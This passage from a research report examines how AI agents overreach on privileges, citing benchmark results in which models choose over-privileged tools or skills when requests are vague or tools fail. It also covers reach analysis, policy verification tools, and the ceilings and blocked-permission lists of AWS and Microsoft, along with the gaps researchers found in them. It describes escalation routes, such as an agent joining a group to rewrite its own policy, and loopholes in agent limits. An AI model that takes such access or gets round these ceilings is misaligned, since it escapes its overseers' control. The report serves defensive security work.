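The exact percentages warrant caution. Llama-3.1-8B's over-privilege rate was 55.9% in the original research and 12.9% in the follow-up, on the same scenarios. In the follow-up, it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, which lowered the rate without making it better at avoiding unnecessary privilege. The labels also separated ordinary from powerful tools perfectly, which a company's own labels might not. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random values, but they tested this on only 100 scenarios and two models.

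### Vague requests

Overreach is common even when no tool fails. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. It tests how agents use *skills*, written guides that tell an agent how to carry out a type of task and where its limits lie. In one test, the agent chooses a skill from a list of 20. In another, it receives a skill and chooses tools from a list of more than 50. Each skill and tool has one of five privilege levels, which the agent doesn't see.

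When choosing a skill, the models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of 600 requests, nearly always by picking one with more privilege than necessary. The failure rate depended heavily on the request's wording, ranging from 3.3% to 16.7% when the necessary authority was fairly clear and from 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording implied a wider scope than the task required.

These results fit the ToolPrivBench follow-up better than the headline figures suggest. Models seldom chose an overly powerful skill when the request was clear, just as the two small Qwen models seldom chose an overly powerful tool when every tool worked. Overreach became far more common when the user was vague or a tool failed. Both happen often in administrative work, where help desks routinely get requests like "Give Alice what she needs for the applications."

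In the second FORTIS test, the models failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of 1,543 requests, even though they had the full text of the skill, including its limits. Clear wording helped less here, and most models still failed on 19.0% to 50.9% of the clearest requests. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat stated limits as advice and that enforcement has to happen outside the model. This is reasonable, but the scoring exaggerates the evidence for it. An answer counts as over-privileged if it contains any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, so adding one harmless read-only tool is scored as a failure, just as picking an administrative tool is. The figures for choosing a skill are more reliable because they compare privilege levels directly.

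Claude Sonnet 4.6's results vary widely with the test. Yang and colleagues found over-privileged use in under 3% of their scenarios, but the same model failed on 40.3% of skill choices in FORTIS. A company can't assume that either number is its own agent's error rate. Newer models may also do better. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels but did not test it as an agent.

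### From choosing a tool to granting access

Both benchmarks give an agent a fixed set of options and record which it picks. An agent that can change permissions can also give itself new options, and the benchmarks provide some evidence about how it might behave. If a model uses an administrator's override because a service was briefly busy, it would be unwise to assume that the same model will hesitate to add a permission to its own role when a request fails.

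An unnecessary use of power in ToolPrivBench ends with the scenario, whereas a grant remains until somebody removes it. The closest match is a group of 91 scenarios in which the powerful tools make lasting changes although a temporary one would do. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most careful model overall, had its highest rate of unnecessary use there, at 6.6%. That is only about six scenarios, so it may be chance, but GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7 also had their highest rates in this group. An agent that is careful about using administrator powers may be less careful about making lasting changes.

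A larger gap is that Yang and colleagues told the model that generated their scenarios never to use failures such as "permission denied", because those might give the agent a legitimate reason to seek more privilege. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excludes the situation in which human administrators most often grant too much access. Researchers could test this situation directly by refusing an agent's request, letting it edit the policy, and comparing the permission it adds with the one it lacked. The *Multiview* problems would be a good starting point because human participants have already attempted them.

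These experiments don't show that agents make worse individual decisions than people, because no human administrators completed ToolPrivBench or FORTIS, and the participants who produced insecure fixes 44.0% of the time were doing a different task. The volume of changes is a stronger reason to expect more surplus access. Agents can make many changes quickly, they constantly meet failures and vague requests, and granting too much access gets them past a failure just as it does for a person.

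### Can reviews and automatic removal keep up?

The traditional remedy is a periodic access review, in which managers confirm or withdraw each entry on a list of who has access to what. Confirming an entry causes the manager no trouble that day, while withdrawing one may stop somebody's work and lead to a complaint. The same imbalance that let excess access build up therefore discourages reviewers from removing it. Every agent's grants also lengthen the list, leaving reviewers less time for each entry.

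People do approve most of what software asks them to approve. Parkinson and colleagues, in the agent-planning paper, cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence about access reviews, because many of those prompts probably should have been approved, and a prompt interrupts a task the user wants to finish, while a quarterly review does not. To measure rubber-stamping, an organization could add some entries that a careful reviewer should reject and count how many are approved. It could run the same check on reviews that use an assistant such as Microsoft's Access Review Agent, since a manager who follows the agent's recommendations without reading the reasons is still rubber-stamping.

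Automatic removal does not depend on a reluctant manager. Software records which permissions an identity uses over a period, often 90 days, and withdraws the rest. This should work well for a program that does the same job every night. It is riskier for rare duties, such as closing the annual accounts, because people notice the missing permission only when the work fails. An administrator then has to restore access under time pressure, with a poor error message. Those conditions lead to excessive grants in the first place, so the new permission could be broader than the one the software removed. Recording the exact permission and restoring only that would avoid this.

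General-purpose agents cause a further problem because they need different permissions for different tasks. Over 90 days, an agent may summarize issues, repair a build and update a database, and it will have used the permissions for all three. Automatic removal of unused permissions would therefore keep them all, although no single task needed more than a few. Parkinson and colleagues propose penalizing an agent for authority it holds but doesn't use, and letting it give that authority back between tasks. They have not yet tested whether agents would give it back reliably.

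The tool-choice experiments also weaken the assumption that every permission in use is needed. An agent that turns to an administrative tool whenever an ordinary one is briefly unavailable will leave regular entries in the log. Software that checks only for use will then keep the administrative permission and may withdraw the ordinary one. To catch this, a reviewer would have to check whether a less powerful tool could have done the tasks behind the entries.

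## How can an organization work out in advance what a permission change would open up?

Before granting a permission, an administrator needs to know what the recipient could do afterward, including any further permissions it could obtain by using the new one. Usage logs show only which permissions an identity has already used. Computer scientists have worked on predicting the effects of new permissions since the 1970s, and cloud companies now automate parts of this work.

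### Defining reach

Suppose an organization's authorization state today is S₀. An agent can make certain changes to it, and each change produces a new state, in which the agent may be able to make changes that it couldn't make before. The agent's *reach* is the set of every permission it could exercise in S₀ or in any state it could bring about through a sequence of such changes. If P(S) stands for the permissions that the agent can exercise in state S, either itself or by making another identity act for it, then

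Reach(S₀) = P(S₀) ∪ P(S₁) ∪ P(S₂) ∪ …

Here S₁, S₂ and the rest are all the states that the agent can produce from S₀, and the symbol ∪ pools the sets.

In a hypothetical example, a company's cloud account has 200 permissions, and its onboarding agent has three of them. The agent can read the staff directory, read the member list of the release group and edit that list. Members of the release group have four permissions over the company's deployment code and can change the code without anyone else's approval. The pipeline that runs the code can rewrite the policies of ten roles, including the agent's own.

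| State | What the agent has done | Permissions it can exercise |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | Nothing yet | 3 |
| S₁ | Added itself to the release group | 3 + 4 + 10 = 17 |
| S₂ | Changed the code so that the pipeline gives its role full access | 200 |

The agent holds three permissions but can reach 200. A reviewer who read the agent's policy would find three harmless-looking entries, and would find four more in the release group's policy. Neither document lists the ten policies that the pipeline can rewrite.

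The same calculation shows what a proposed grant would open up. Before the company let the agent edit the group, the agent had two permissions and a reach of two. That one additional permission increased its reach by 198. When an agent changes somebody else's access, for example by adding an analyst to the group, the company should compare the analyst's reach before and after the change.

The answer also depends on whom the company trusts. If a colleague had to approve every change to the deployment code, and the company trusted that colleague never to approve a harmful one, the agent's reach would fall to seven at most. *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, by Jha, Li and colleagues, builds this assumption into its definition by leaving out any change that a trusted person would have to start. In its example, a bank forbids anyone to be a loan officer and a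 cashier at the same time. Bob, a loan officer, can become a cashier only after the administrator in charge of loan officers removes him from that role. If the bank trusts that administrator, the analysis leaves out the removal, so Bob can't become a cashier. Because removing one role can make another available, an exact calculation has to consider removals as well as grants.

### Why no method works for every system

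Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this question for every possible permission system. In their model, a table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing that they might access. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying rows and columns. For example, one command might let a file's owner give a colleague the right to read it. Harrison and colleagues ask whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that lacked it.

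Their proof shows that a permission system can simulate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape as a user who "owns" the user representing the next cell. A right that the user has over itself stands for the symbol in the cell, and another stands for the machine's current state. Each command imitates one move by checking for the current state and symbol and replacing them with the new ones. When the machine runs past the used part of the tape, a command creates another user. The right that stands for a chosen final state appears in the table exactly when the machine enters that state. An algorithm that could always predict permissions could therefore determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter a chosen final state, which no algorithm can do.

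Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the main result stands. They showed that the result also holds for the narrower question an administrator is more likely to ask, whether a particular user could gain a particular right over a particular object.

The theorem rules out a universal method, but an organization needs an answer only for its own system. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages, where no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers routinely prove that their own grammars are unambiguous.

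A real system also has a limited number of accounts and files, so the question is answerable in principle. But even if commands can't create anything, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The time that every known method takes can grow exponentially with the size of such a system. Proving that access is impossible also tends to be harder than proving that it is possible, because a short list of steps is enough to demonstrate a route. Harrison and colleagues thought that comparably short proofs of safety probably don't always exist, even for very simple systems in which each command makes a single change.

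### Systems simple enough to analyze

The question is much easier to answer under some restrictions. The *take-grant model* draws a permission system as a graph, with arrows showing who has which rights over whom. Its rules are fixed. A user with the "take" right over another identity can acquire any right that identity has, and a user with the "grant" right can pass on its own rights. The only other changes users can make are to create new identities and objects or give up rights.

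Bishop sets out the resulting test in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. Users joined by take or grant arrows form a cluster, and if they cooperate, any of them can obtain any right that another member has. A program finds these clusters and the permitted links between them, then checks whether a chain of these leads to someone who can supply the right. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, even though users can create unlimited new objects. A similar, equally fast test determines whether someone could obtain a right without any of its original holders giving it away.

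Take-grant analysis is fast because the model has only four rules. AWS has far more ways to change access, and its policies can include conditions, so a take-grant graph would only roughly approximate an AWS account.

Role-based systems are closer to what companies use. Jha and colleagues studied a well-known scheme in which administrators can assign a role only to people who meet its conditions. How hard it is to find out whether someone could ever get a given role depends on what kinds of conditions those are.

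| Rules of the system | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Some roles require others, some exclude others, and administrators can remove roles | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, but administrators can never remove roles | NP-complete: a program can check a proposed route quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly |
| Some roles require others, but none exclude each other | Time proportional to the size of the system |
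| No role requires another, though some may exclude each other | At most, time proportional to the square of the size |

Mutually exclusive roles, a common safeguard against fraud, therefore make reach harder to calculate. Oracle's database is an example of the easy case in the last row because it sets no conditions on assigning a role.

Worst cases may be rare in practice. Jha and colleagues ran two existing solvers on a desktop computer of the time. In one test with 100 roles and 250 rules, neither solver finished until a preparatory program discarded the rules that couldn't affect the answer. With the remaining 20 rules, both finished in less than a second. A test with only 25 roles was much harder because 57 of its 79 rules remained. One solver took 73 seconds and the other ran out of memory. The number of relevant rules mattered more than the size of the organization, which is encouraging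 for large companies. But the researchers constructed these cases by hand or generated them at random, and a real company's rules could depend on each other more.

Their method also assumes that ordinary roles never let their holders administer roles. *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, by Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, explains that this assumption greatly simplifies the analysis. Without it, the only method then known was to track every user at once, which produced too many combinations for a useful tool. The invented company breaks the assumption, since joining an ordinary group of engineers brings control over ten policies. Any organization whose agents can edit groups should check whether membership in any ordinary group brings similar control.

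In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues connect the same kind of analysis with planning in artificial intelligence, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. An agent that looks for a way around a refused request is doing a small search of this kind, though it may not intend to gain authority.

An organization can avoid the hard cases by accepting an overestimate. It ignores every rule that bars someone from a role and assumes that nobody ever loses a permission. The program then only has to add permissions until no more follow, as in the third row of the table. The result may include routes that a real restriction would block, but it can't omit any route that the model contains. When an agent can change permissions, overestimating is usually better than missing a route, because people can dismiss a false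 alarm but won't investigate a route that the program never reported.

### Following routes through an identity graph

An *identity graph* applies this idea to a company's accounts. A program collects the users, groups, roles, policies and resources from each system. It draws an arrow from one identity to another if the first can act as the second, change it or alter something it relies on. Starting from the agent, the program follows the arrows and lists everything it reaches. In the invented company, the path runs from the agent to the release group, the deployment code, the pipeline and then the ten policies. To test a proposed change, the program adds it to a copy of the graph and repeats the search.

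Correctly identifying which permissions lead to further access is harder than tracing the paths between them. According to *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, preventing privilege escalation often requires analyzing relationships across several services, and tools that look for patterns in policy text can both raise false alarms and miss real problems. For example, a tool that searches for policies allowing every operation will flag one that a "deny" elsewhere makes harmless, and it may overlook a policy that lists the dangerous operations one by one.

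Some steps also need two permissions together, such as permission to start a server and permission to assign a powerful role to it. A simple graph in which each arrow stands for one permission can't represent this, but a practical tool can treat the pair as a single step if its designers know about the combination. Bishop reports that for systems in which nobody can delete anything, the safety question can be answered if each command checks only one condition, but is undecidable if commands can check two.

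Companies with many agents also have to account for one agent influencing another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping this influence as a graph. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Direct communication adds arrows in both directions, because an agent that only receives tasks can still affect the sender through its replies.

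To keep the graph manageable, Parisel includes an arrow only if its score passes a threshold. The score is higher when the resources the two agents can use are further apart in the organization, and when those resources are more sensitive. Two resources that share only the company as a whole score ½, and two in the same department score ⅛, before an adjustment for sensitivity that can at most double the score. A link between finance and engineering would therefore rank above one within engineering.

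This could reveal an agent that has little access but approves access for others, which a review of individual permissions might miss. The security team has to choose the threshold, but a low one could connect nearly every agent. Parisel demonstrates the method on an illustrative company and presents the arrows as potential exposure, not as proof that one agent can make another do anything.

### Comparing a policy before and after a change

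To build an identity graph, an organization needs to know what each policy allows. Reading the policy is an unreliable way to find out, because exceptions and overlapping rules can give an edit effects that its author didn't expect. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, a program that compares two versions of a policy and lists the requests they treat differently.

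Margrave turns the old and new versions of a policy into diagrams of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the requester is a student and whether the action is assigning a grade. Every path through a diagram ends in "permit", "deny", or "no rule applies". The program then compares the two diagrams and records each combination of answers that leads to a different result. These include newly refused requests as well as newly permitted ones, so users can also see whether an edit would lock people out.

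Fisler and colleagues illustrate this with a university that adds teaching assistants to its grading policy. A careless edit gave the assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave listed eight combinations that the new policy permitted and the old one didn't, and four of them involved students' official grades. An administrator who knew that assistants should handle only internal grades would spot the mistake immediately, even without a written rule against it.

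Another test of Margrave used the policy of a working academic conference management system. Converting the policy into a diagram with 50 yes-or-no variables took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds. These diagrams can grow exponentially in the worst case, and Margrave handled only part of the policy language, but the test showed that an exhaustive comparison could be fast enough for everyday use.

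AWS now does something similar on a very large scale. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, an AWS tool that translates policies into logical formulas. A *solver*, a program that finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist, then looks for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. Any request it finds is a concrete example of new access. If it proves that there is none, the new policy is no more permissive than the old one. This proof covers every possible request, including those testers might miss.

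One of their examples shows why this is better than reading the text. The original policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The alternative lets everyone read every file in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The alternative therefore allows any stranger to read the answers and any other file in the folder, such as the class roster, even though its explicit exception makes it look careful.

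Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions about real policies in less than 160 milliseconds. In theory the problem is PSPACE-complete, because policies can contain wildcards that stand for any text, but the worst cases are evidently rare. At the time of the paper, AWS was already using Zelkova many millions of times a day. More recently, the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that cvc5, a solver behind AWS's policy-analysis tools, handles about one billion calls a day, including calls from other Amazon products, such as a tool for checking text against company rules. The analysis is therefore fast enough to keep up with agents, but neither source reports how many harmful changes it has prevented.

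AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes how customers can run the comparison themselves. An administrator edits a policy in AWS's console, opens the "Check for new access" tab and starts the check. The console highlights any statement that grants new access, and the administrator can revise it and try again. AWS charges for each check. Software can also run the comparison, so a company can require it for every change an agent proposes. In one of AWS's examples, it runs whenever a developer submits a code change for review. A second check looks for specific critical permissions and rejects a policy that would let its holder stop or delete the audit log.

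Most legitimate grants add access, so a company that blocked every change that added access would block nearly all the useful ones. Comparing the proposed policy with a different reference policy can be more helpful. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* gives an existing version of the policy as one possible reference, and Backes and colleagues also describe policies that set upper or lower bounds. For an upper bound, a company could write one policy containing the most access any support agent should have, and compare every proposed policy with it. A lower bound would catch edits that remove access people need.

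### When several policies apply

A correct analysis of one policy can still give the wrong answer about a request, because several policies may apply. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role called Ace, in one company's AWS account, requests read access to photos stored in another company's account. Ace's own policy allows this. The policy on the photo store allows access by Ace's account as a whole but doesn't name Ace.

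AWS allows Ace's request because the photo store's owner has trusted the other account, and that account has passed the permission on to Ace. An analyst who checks each policy separately for Ace's name, and requires both to allow the request, will wrongly conclude that AWS refuses it and so underestimate Ace's access.

Barnett and colleagues, all at AWS, built a tool that models this delegation and combines the policies in the same way as AWS's own software. They tested the model against the software and the official documentation, and some of the unusual cases they found led AWS to correct the documentation. An outside company that builds its own model should therefore expect to make mistakes.

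AWS has also tried to make the software that enforces policies easier to verify. In *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!*, a talk announcement, Rungta (2024) says that AWS ran more than a quadrillion tests over several months before switching to a verified authorization engine. AWS designed Cedar, its open-source language for writing the permission rules of individual applications, for automated analysis from the beginning. This makes each policy easier to check but doesn't by itself determine who can edit the policies.

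For the same reason, none of these comparisons would have protected the invented company from the agent's first move. Adding a member to a group changes no policy, so a tool that compares policy texts would find no difference. The tool can miss a change to a server's tag in the same way. It could catch the second move, in which the pipeline rewrites a policy, but only if the check runs somewhere the agent can't edit. Otherwise, an agent that can change the deployment code might remove the check. A company therefore needs an identity graph to find sequences of changes, and policy analysis to determine what each resulting state allows.

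### Routes missing from the model

Every method so far depends on a complete list of the identities that an agent can use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents, and found that an agent's access can extend beyond its own role. Agents there can run code through a code interpreter, which has its own role, and the code uses the interpreter's permissions instead of the agent's. AWS's starter toolkit also created default roles that allowed an agent to use every code interpreter in the account and call any other agent. To calculate such an agent's reach, an analyst would have to include the permissions of all those interpreters and agents, even if nobody changed a grant.

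Palo Alto Networks sells products for this problem, but AWS didn't dispute the finding. After Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025, AWS told it that the automatically generated roles "should never be used in a production system". AWS's documentation now warns that they are for development and testing.

More ordinary setups also involve several identities. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* distinguishes an agent's own directory identity, the role its software runs under, the temporary credentials for a particular call and the identity of the user it is working for. The agent's calls may also pass through a gateway with its own role, which needs enough access for all the tools behind it. A model that includes only one of these identities could make the agent's reach look larger or smaller than it is.

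**Code** is difficult to include because a pipeline can run almost any program, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. The safe assumption is that anyone who can change the code can use every permission the pipeline has. In the invented example, the count of ten policies after the agent's first move rests on that assumption. The assumption exaggerates the risk if the pipeline accepts only a few kinds of change, but an analyst would have to verify that restriction before relying on it.

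Deciding which people to include in the graph is harder. When an employee at Meta followed an in-house agent's wrong advice, the change used the employee's authority, so a graph of the agent's permissions would have had no arrow for it. Adding an arrow from the agent to everyone who might read its advice would make its reach almost as large as the company's whole system, which is too broad to guide any decision. Leaving those arrows out means trusting employees to check the advice. A reasonable compromise is to draw arrows only to people who regularly approve or carry out the agent's recommendations, such as managers who use an assistant for access reviews.

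Reading information can also give someone more access. Bishop treats the transfer of information separately from the transfer of rights, since someone can show a document to a person who has no right to open it. A policy tool will classify permission to read a configuration file as read-only, but if the file contains an access key, the reader can act as another identity. The key may work in a system run by a different company, whose permissions the graph doesn't include. Searching readable files for credentials and adding an arrow to the graph for each one would catch some of these cases.

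The software may also fail to enforce the rules in the model. Bishop distinguishes a *safe* system, in which the rules never lead to unauthorized access, from a *secure* one, which also implements those rules correctly. If Meta's explanation is right, its account-recovery tool implemented a rule incorrectly, and analyzing the intended rule would not have revealed the problem. Only a test of the running tool could have done so, which is a reason to introduce even a well-analyzed change in stages.

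Finally, the authorization state can change after the analysis but before the requested change takes effect. Suppose one agent asks to add an analyst to a group while another asks to give that group access to payroll. Each request may pass a check against the current state, yet together they let the analyst read payroll. This is probably uncommon with human administrators, but if many agents make changes at once, the company would need to check each request against a state that includes every change already approved, and repeat the check just before applying the change.

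An organization can estimate how much its model leaves out by testing it on past mistakes. For each incident in which someone gained access they shouldn't have had, it would reconstruct the authorization state just beforehand, calculate that person's or agent's reach, and check whether it included the access they gained. The incidents that the model fails to predict would show which arrows to add to it.

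## Which permission changes should an agent be unable to make?

An organization will rarely find every way an agent could gain access, so it also needs limits that hold when the agent uses one it missed. The main tool is a ceiling on the agent's permissions, which applies even if the agent grants itself more.

### How a ceiling works

Let G be the permissions that an identity's grants allow and C the permissions that its ceiling allows. The identity can use only what is in both sets:

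Effective permissions = G ∩ C

AWS calls the limit on a single user's or role's permissions a *permissions boundary*. *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Shirley, whose boundary allows only storage, monitoring and virtual servers. If her only policy lets her create new users, she can do nothing, because the policy and the boundary have no permissions in common.

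A ceiling would have helped the invented company whose onboarding agent could edit a group's member list and from there reach the whole cloud account. If the company had set the ceiling at the agent's original three permissions, the agent would have gained nothing by joining the release group, because the ceiling would have excluded changing the deployment code. But the agent could still have added a different account to the group, because a ceiling limits only the permissions the agent itself can use.

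### Accounts that an agent creates

AWS closes this gap for new users by making the administrator who creates them attach a permissions boundary, which sets the most each user can be allowed to do. In AWS's example, María runs a company's AWS account and wants Zhang to create users for her. She writes one boundary for the new users and another for Zhang. Zhang's boundary lets him create a user, or change a user's policies, only if that user has the boundary María wrote for new users. It also stops him from editing either boundary or removing one from any user, including himself.

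Zhang forgets to attach the boundary when he creates an account for Nikhil, and AWS denies the request. On his second try he attaches it and gives Nikhil a policy with full access to IAM. Nikhil still can't create users or edit his own policies, because the boundary lets him do little in IAM beyond managing his own password and keys. An onboarding agent could do Zhang's job, and a careless grant would stay within the limits María set.

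María still has to trust Zhang with more access than his own permissions give him. AWS points out that he can create a user who can open storage that he can't open himself, so an agent in his position could reach everything that the ceiling for new accounts allows. Zhang can also reset passwords and create access keys for any user except María, so that he can help people who have trouble signing in. If the company had a second administrator, Zhang could take over that person's account, which would have no ceiling. A company that adapts this example for an agent should prevent the agent from changing or creating credentials for any account with more access than the ceiling allows.

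Boundaries have another gap, because resources can have policies of their own. Nikhil's boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys, but if the policy on a secret there names Nikhil, he can read that secret. A resource's policy can't let him into the company's log storage, because his boundary explicitly denies it. Naming a role in a resource's policy doesn't bypass the role's boundary, but naming a particular session of the role does. An agent's ceiling should therefore explicitly deny whatever the agent must never touch, especially if the agent can edit policies on resources.

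### Limits for a whole organization

Large customers divide their work among many AWS accounts and can limit permissions in all of them at once. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes policies under which every level of the organization above an account must allow an action before anyone in the account can take it. An account's administrator can't get around this by giving someone full administrative rights. This suits agents well, because the team that runs the agent usually doesn't control these policies.

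However, the policies don't apply to the management account, from which the customer runs the organization, or to the special roles that AWS services use to act for customers. An agent in the management account therefore has no organization-wide limit on its permissions. If an administrator switches off this type of policy, AWS detaches every policy of that type and doesn't reattach them when the type is switched back on.

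An account could also escape its restrictions by leaving the organization. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes a preset policy, "BlockOrgEscape", that customers can't change and that stops anyone in a project from closing the account or taking it out of the organization. The policy is part of a new setup that AWS has released to a limited number of customers.

### What has to stay out of the agent's control

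A ceiling works only if the agent can't edit the ceiling, its own settings, or the software that applies them. For example, if a deployment pipeline applies a company's boundary policies, an agent that can get changes accepted into the pipeline's files can rewrite its own ceiling without any IAM permissions.

A similar problem arises when an agent acts through another identity. The code interpreters that Unit 42 examined have their own roles, so a boundary on an agent's role wouldn't have limited them, and their roles need boundaries too.

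At a minimum, then, an agent should be unable to:

- change its own grants, group memberships or ceiling
- create an identity without a ceiling, or remove the ceiling from an existing one
- add credentials to an identity that has more access than the agent's ceiling allows
- edit the pipeline, template or policy service that controls any of these
- switch off organization-wide limits or move its account out of their range

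### Microsoft's limits on agents

Microsoft has built limits of this kind into Entra Agent ID, the part of its identity service that gives agents their own accounts, because it says many powerful functions are designed for a human administrator "with careful intent". Customers can't make an agent a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator, or give it a custom role. Agents also can't join groups that can hold administrative roles.

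Microsoft also blocks agents from receiving some permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change data in its services. For example, an agent can't receive permission to manage all applications or all user accounts, even if an administrator approves it. One version of the list of blocked permissions has about 60 entries.

Compass Security, a security-testing company, examined these limits for about two weeks in mid-2026. It tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to an agent. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. Many of the allowed permissions are narrow, but Compass rated six as dangerous. Some allowed permissions and roles have much the same effect as ones that Microsoft blocks.

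| Barred for agents | Allowed for agents | What both make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Application.ReadWrite.All | Application.ReadUpdate.All | Adding credentials to existing applications |
| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory | RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory | Assigning administrative roles |
| Group Administrator role | Windows 365 Administrator role | Managing security groups |
| Agent ID Administrator role | AI Administrator role | Changing the credentials behind other agents |

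The second row matters most because, although no agent can be a Global Administrator, an agent's account could make a person one in Compass's demonstration. The last row assumes that the AI Administrator role works the same way for an agent as for a human administrator. Some omissions from Microsoft's blocked list are small. The list includes the "privileged access" permissions for the directory and for Azure resources, but not the matching permission for groups, which is one of Compass's six.

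Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, has a separate set of roles, and Compass found no limits on which of them an agent can hold. An agent can be the Owner of Azure resources, which lets it decide who else can use them. These results contradict Microsoft's statement that "tenant-wide write or control isn't allowed for agents" (a tenant is one organization's directory).

Microsoft has since added the Security Reader role, which Compass had found missing, to its list of roles that agents can hold. Microsoft's guide gives four examples of blocked permissions, none of them among the six, and says that the lists will change. Compass also warns that its results may soon be out of date, and it didn't consider sign-in rules that might stop some agents. A customer should therefore repeat the test in its own directory before relying on the limits.

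### Permissions inherited from a template

An agent may have permissions that its own account doesn't list. In Entra Agent ID, each agent comes from a *blueprint*, a template that can serve many agents. Agents can inherit permissions from the blueprint. According to the Microsoft guide reproduced in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), new agents can then start work without anyone approving their permissions.

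Compass explains that agents inherit a permission only if the blueprint marks it as inheritable and an administrator has approved it for the blueprint in that organization. The inheritable list is a weak limit because it can name a whole service instead of single permissions, and agents then inherit everything the administrator approves for that service. An administrator can also grant permissions to an agent directly, without using the list.

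Compass found that inherited permissions don't appear when an administrator looks up the agent's account. To find them, a reviewer has to combine the blueprint's settings with the organization's approvals. A manager who checks agents one at a time could see few permissions on each and miss the ones they share.

The blueprint also holds the credentials for all its agents, so anyone who can add a credential to it can act as any of them. If the blueprint belongs to an outside vendor, the vendor keeps those credentials. A company should treat anyone who controls a blueprint as having the combined permissions of every agent made from it, and no agent should be able to edit its own blueprint.

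### When the software enforces the wrong limit

People with the Agent ID Administrator role manage blueprints and agents. Microsoft's documentation said the role was limited to agent-related accounts, but in February 2026 the identity-security company Silverfort found that people with the role could also take over the accounts of ordinary applications (*Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*). Anyone who took over an application's account also gained any administrative rights it had.

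Silverfort suspects the fault came from how Microsoft built agent identities. They use the same underlying type of account as applications, and the permission check apparently didn't distinguish between the two. Microsoft confirmed the behavior on March 26 and had fully rolled out a fix by April 9, about six weeks after the discovery.

About 99% of Silverfort's customers had at least one highly privileged application account that a person with the role could have targeted. Just over half used agent identities, and nearly half of those customers had more than 100. A security vendor's customers may not be typical, and few had assigned the role, so the actual exposure was probably much lower than 99%. But an analyst who relied on Microsoft's documentation would have miscalculated what anyone with the role could reach.

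Other limits on agent accounts worked well. Compass later ran roughly 460 tests to see which roles and permissions could alter agents and blueprints, and only 60 attempts succeeded. The two roles for managing ordinary applications couldn't control agents at all, and the people a company names as an agent's sponsors could only add more sponsors.

### Forbidden names and allowed changes

Microsoft's list of blocked Graph permissions lets some harmful ones through because it blocks permissions by name rather than by what they allow. Platforms offer many operations with overlapping effects and keep adding more, so whoever maintains the list has to find every permission that has the same effect as a blocked one. A single omission can let an agent do what the rest of the list was meant to prevent.

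Rules that deny actions by name can also stop working. AWS once used special action names for requests that agents sent through AWS's own tool servers, and customers could write rules denying those actions. AWS now says those rules "no longer have any effect" and customers need to rewrite them in a different form. A company that missed the change would still see the rule in its policy, even though it no longer blocks anything.

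A list of allowed changes is safer than a list of forbidden ones because an omission only blocks useful work, and somebody will complain about it. Azure supports such lists. Microsoft's *Delegate Azure access management to others* gives the example of an administrator, Alice, who wants Dara to handle some access requests. Under the older method, Dara would receive a role that lets her assign any role to anyone, including herself. Under the newer one, Alice adds a condition, and Azure then lets Dara assign only two backup roles, and only to the Marketing and Sales groups.

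Dara can therefore make only four grants, and a reviewer can check each of them in advance. Alice could also set a different rule for removals, such as letting Dara remove any role but assign only two. Microsoft recommends the same method for automated accounts that would otherwise need full permissions, and an agent could use it too. But the method would fail if the agent could also edit the Marketing group's membership.

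A list of allowed roles can also be too generous. Microsoft's list of administrative roles that agents can hold has more than 80 entries, including AI Administrator, Exchange Administrator and an approver role. Roles on the list can also gain powers later. In March 2026, according to Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, AI Administrators gained the power to approve permissions for apps and agents across an organization, except for the Graph permissions that programs use without a signed-in person. A company that had already allowed an agent to hold that role would have given it more authority without changing anything. Someone therefore needs to review the list whenever the platform redefines a role.

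### Agents that can only propose

The strictest option is to let an agent propose changes but not make them. Microsoft's agent for sign-in rules comes close to this, since it offers suggestions and report-only policies. An agent that can only propose changes can consider any change, because none takes effect until a person acts.

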